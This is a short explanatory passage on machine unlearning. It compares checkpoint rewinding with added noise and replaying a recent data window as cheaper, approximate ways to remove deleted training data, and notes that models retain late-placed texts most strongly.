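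Repeating only the end of training takes less computing, but the removal is no longer exact. In *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), the developer returns to a checkpoint a fixed number of steps before the end and continues training on the retained data. The deleted data may already have influenced that checkpoint, so the method adds random noise to the parameters and offers an approximate guarantee. *Form and Function* (2026) tested replaying a recent window of data, which also rebuilds the optimizer state. This came close to exact recovery when all the deleted data lay inside the window, but it was less effective the earlier the deleted data appeared in training.

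If developers know in advance which texts people may ask them to delete, they could put those texts near the end of training, where replay takes the least computing. But work by Lesci and colleagues and the Hubble experiments both showed that models retain late texts most strongly. Putting the texts early reduces how much the model retains, but exact removal then takes almost as much computing as retraining from scratch.
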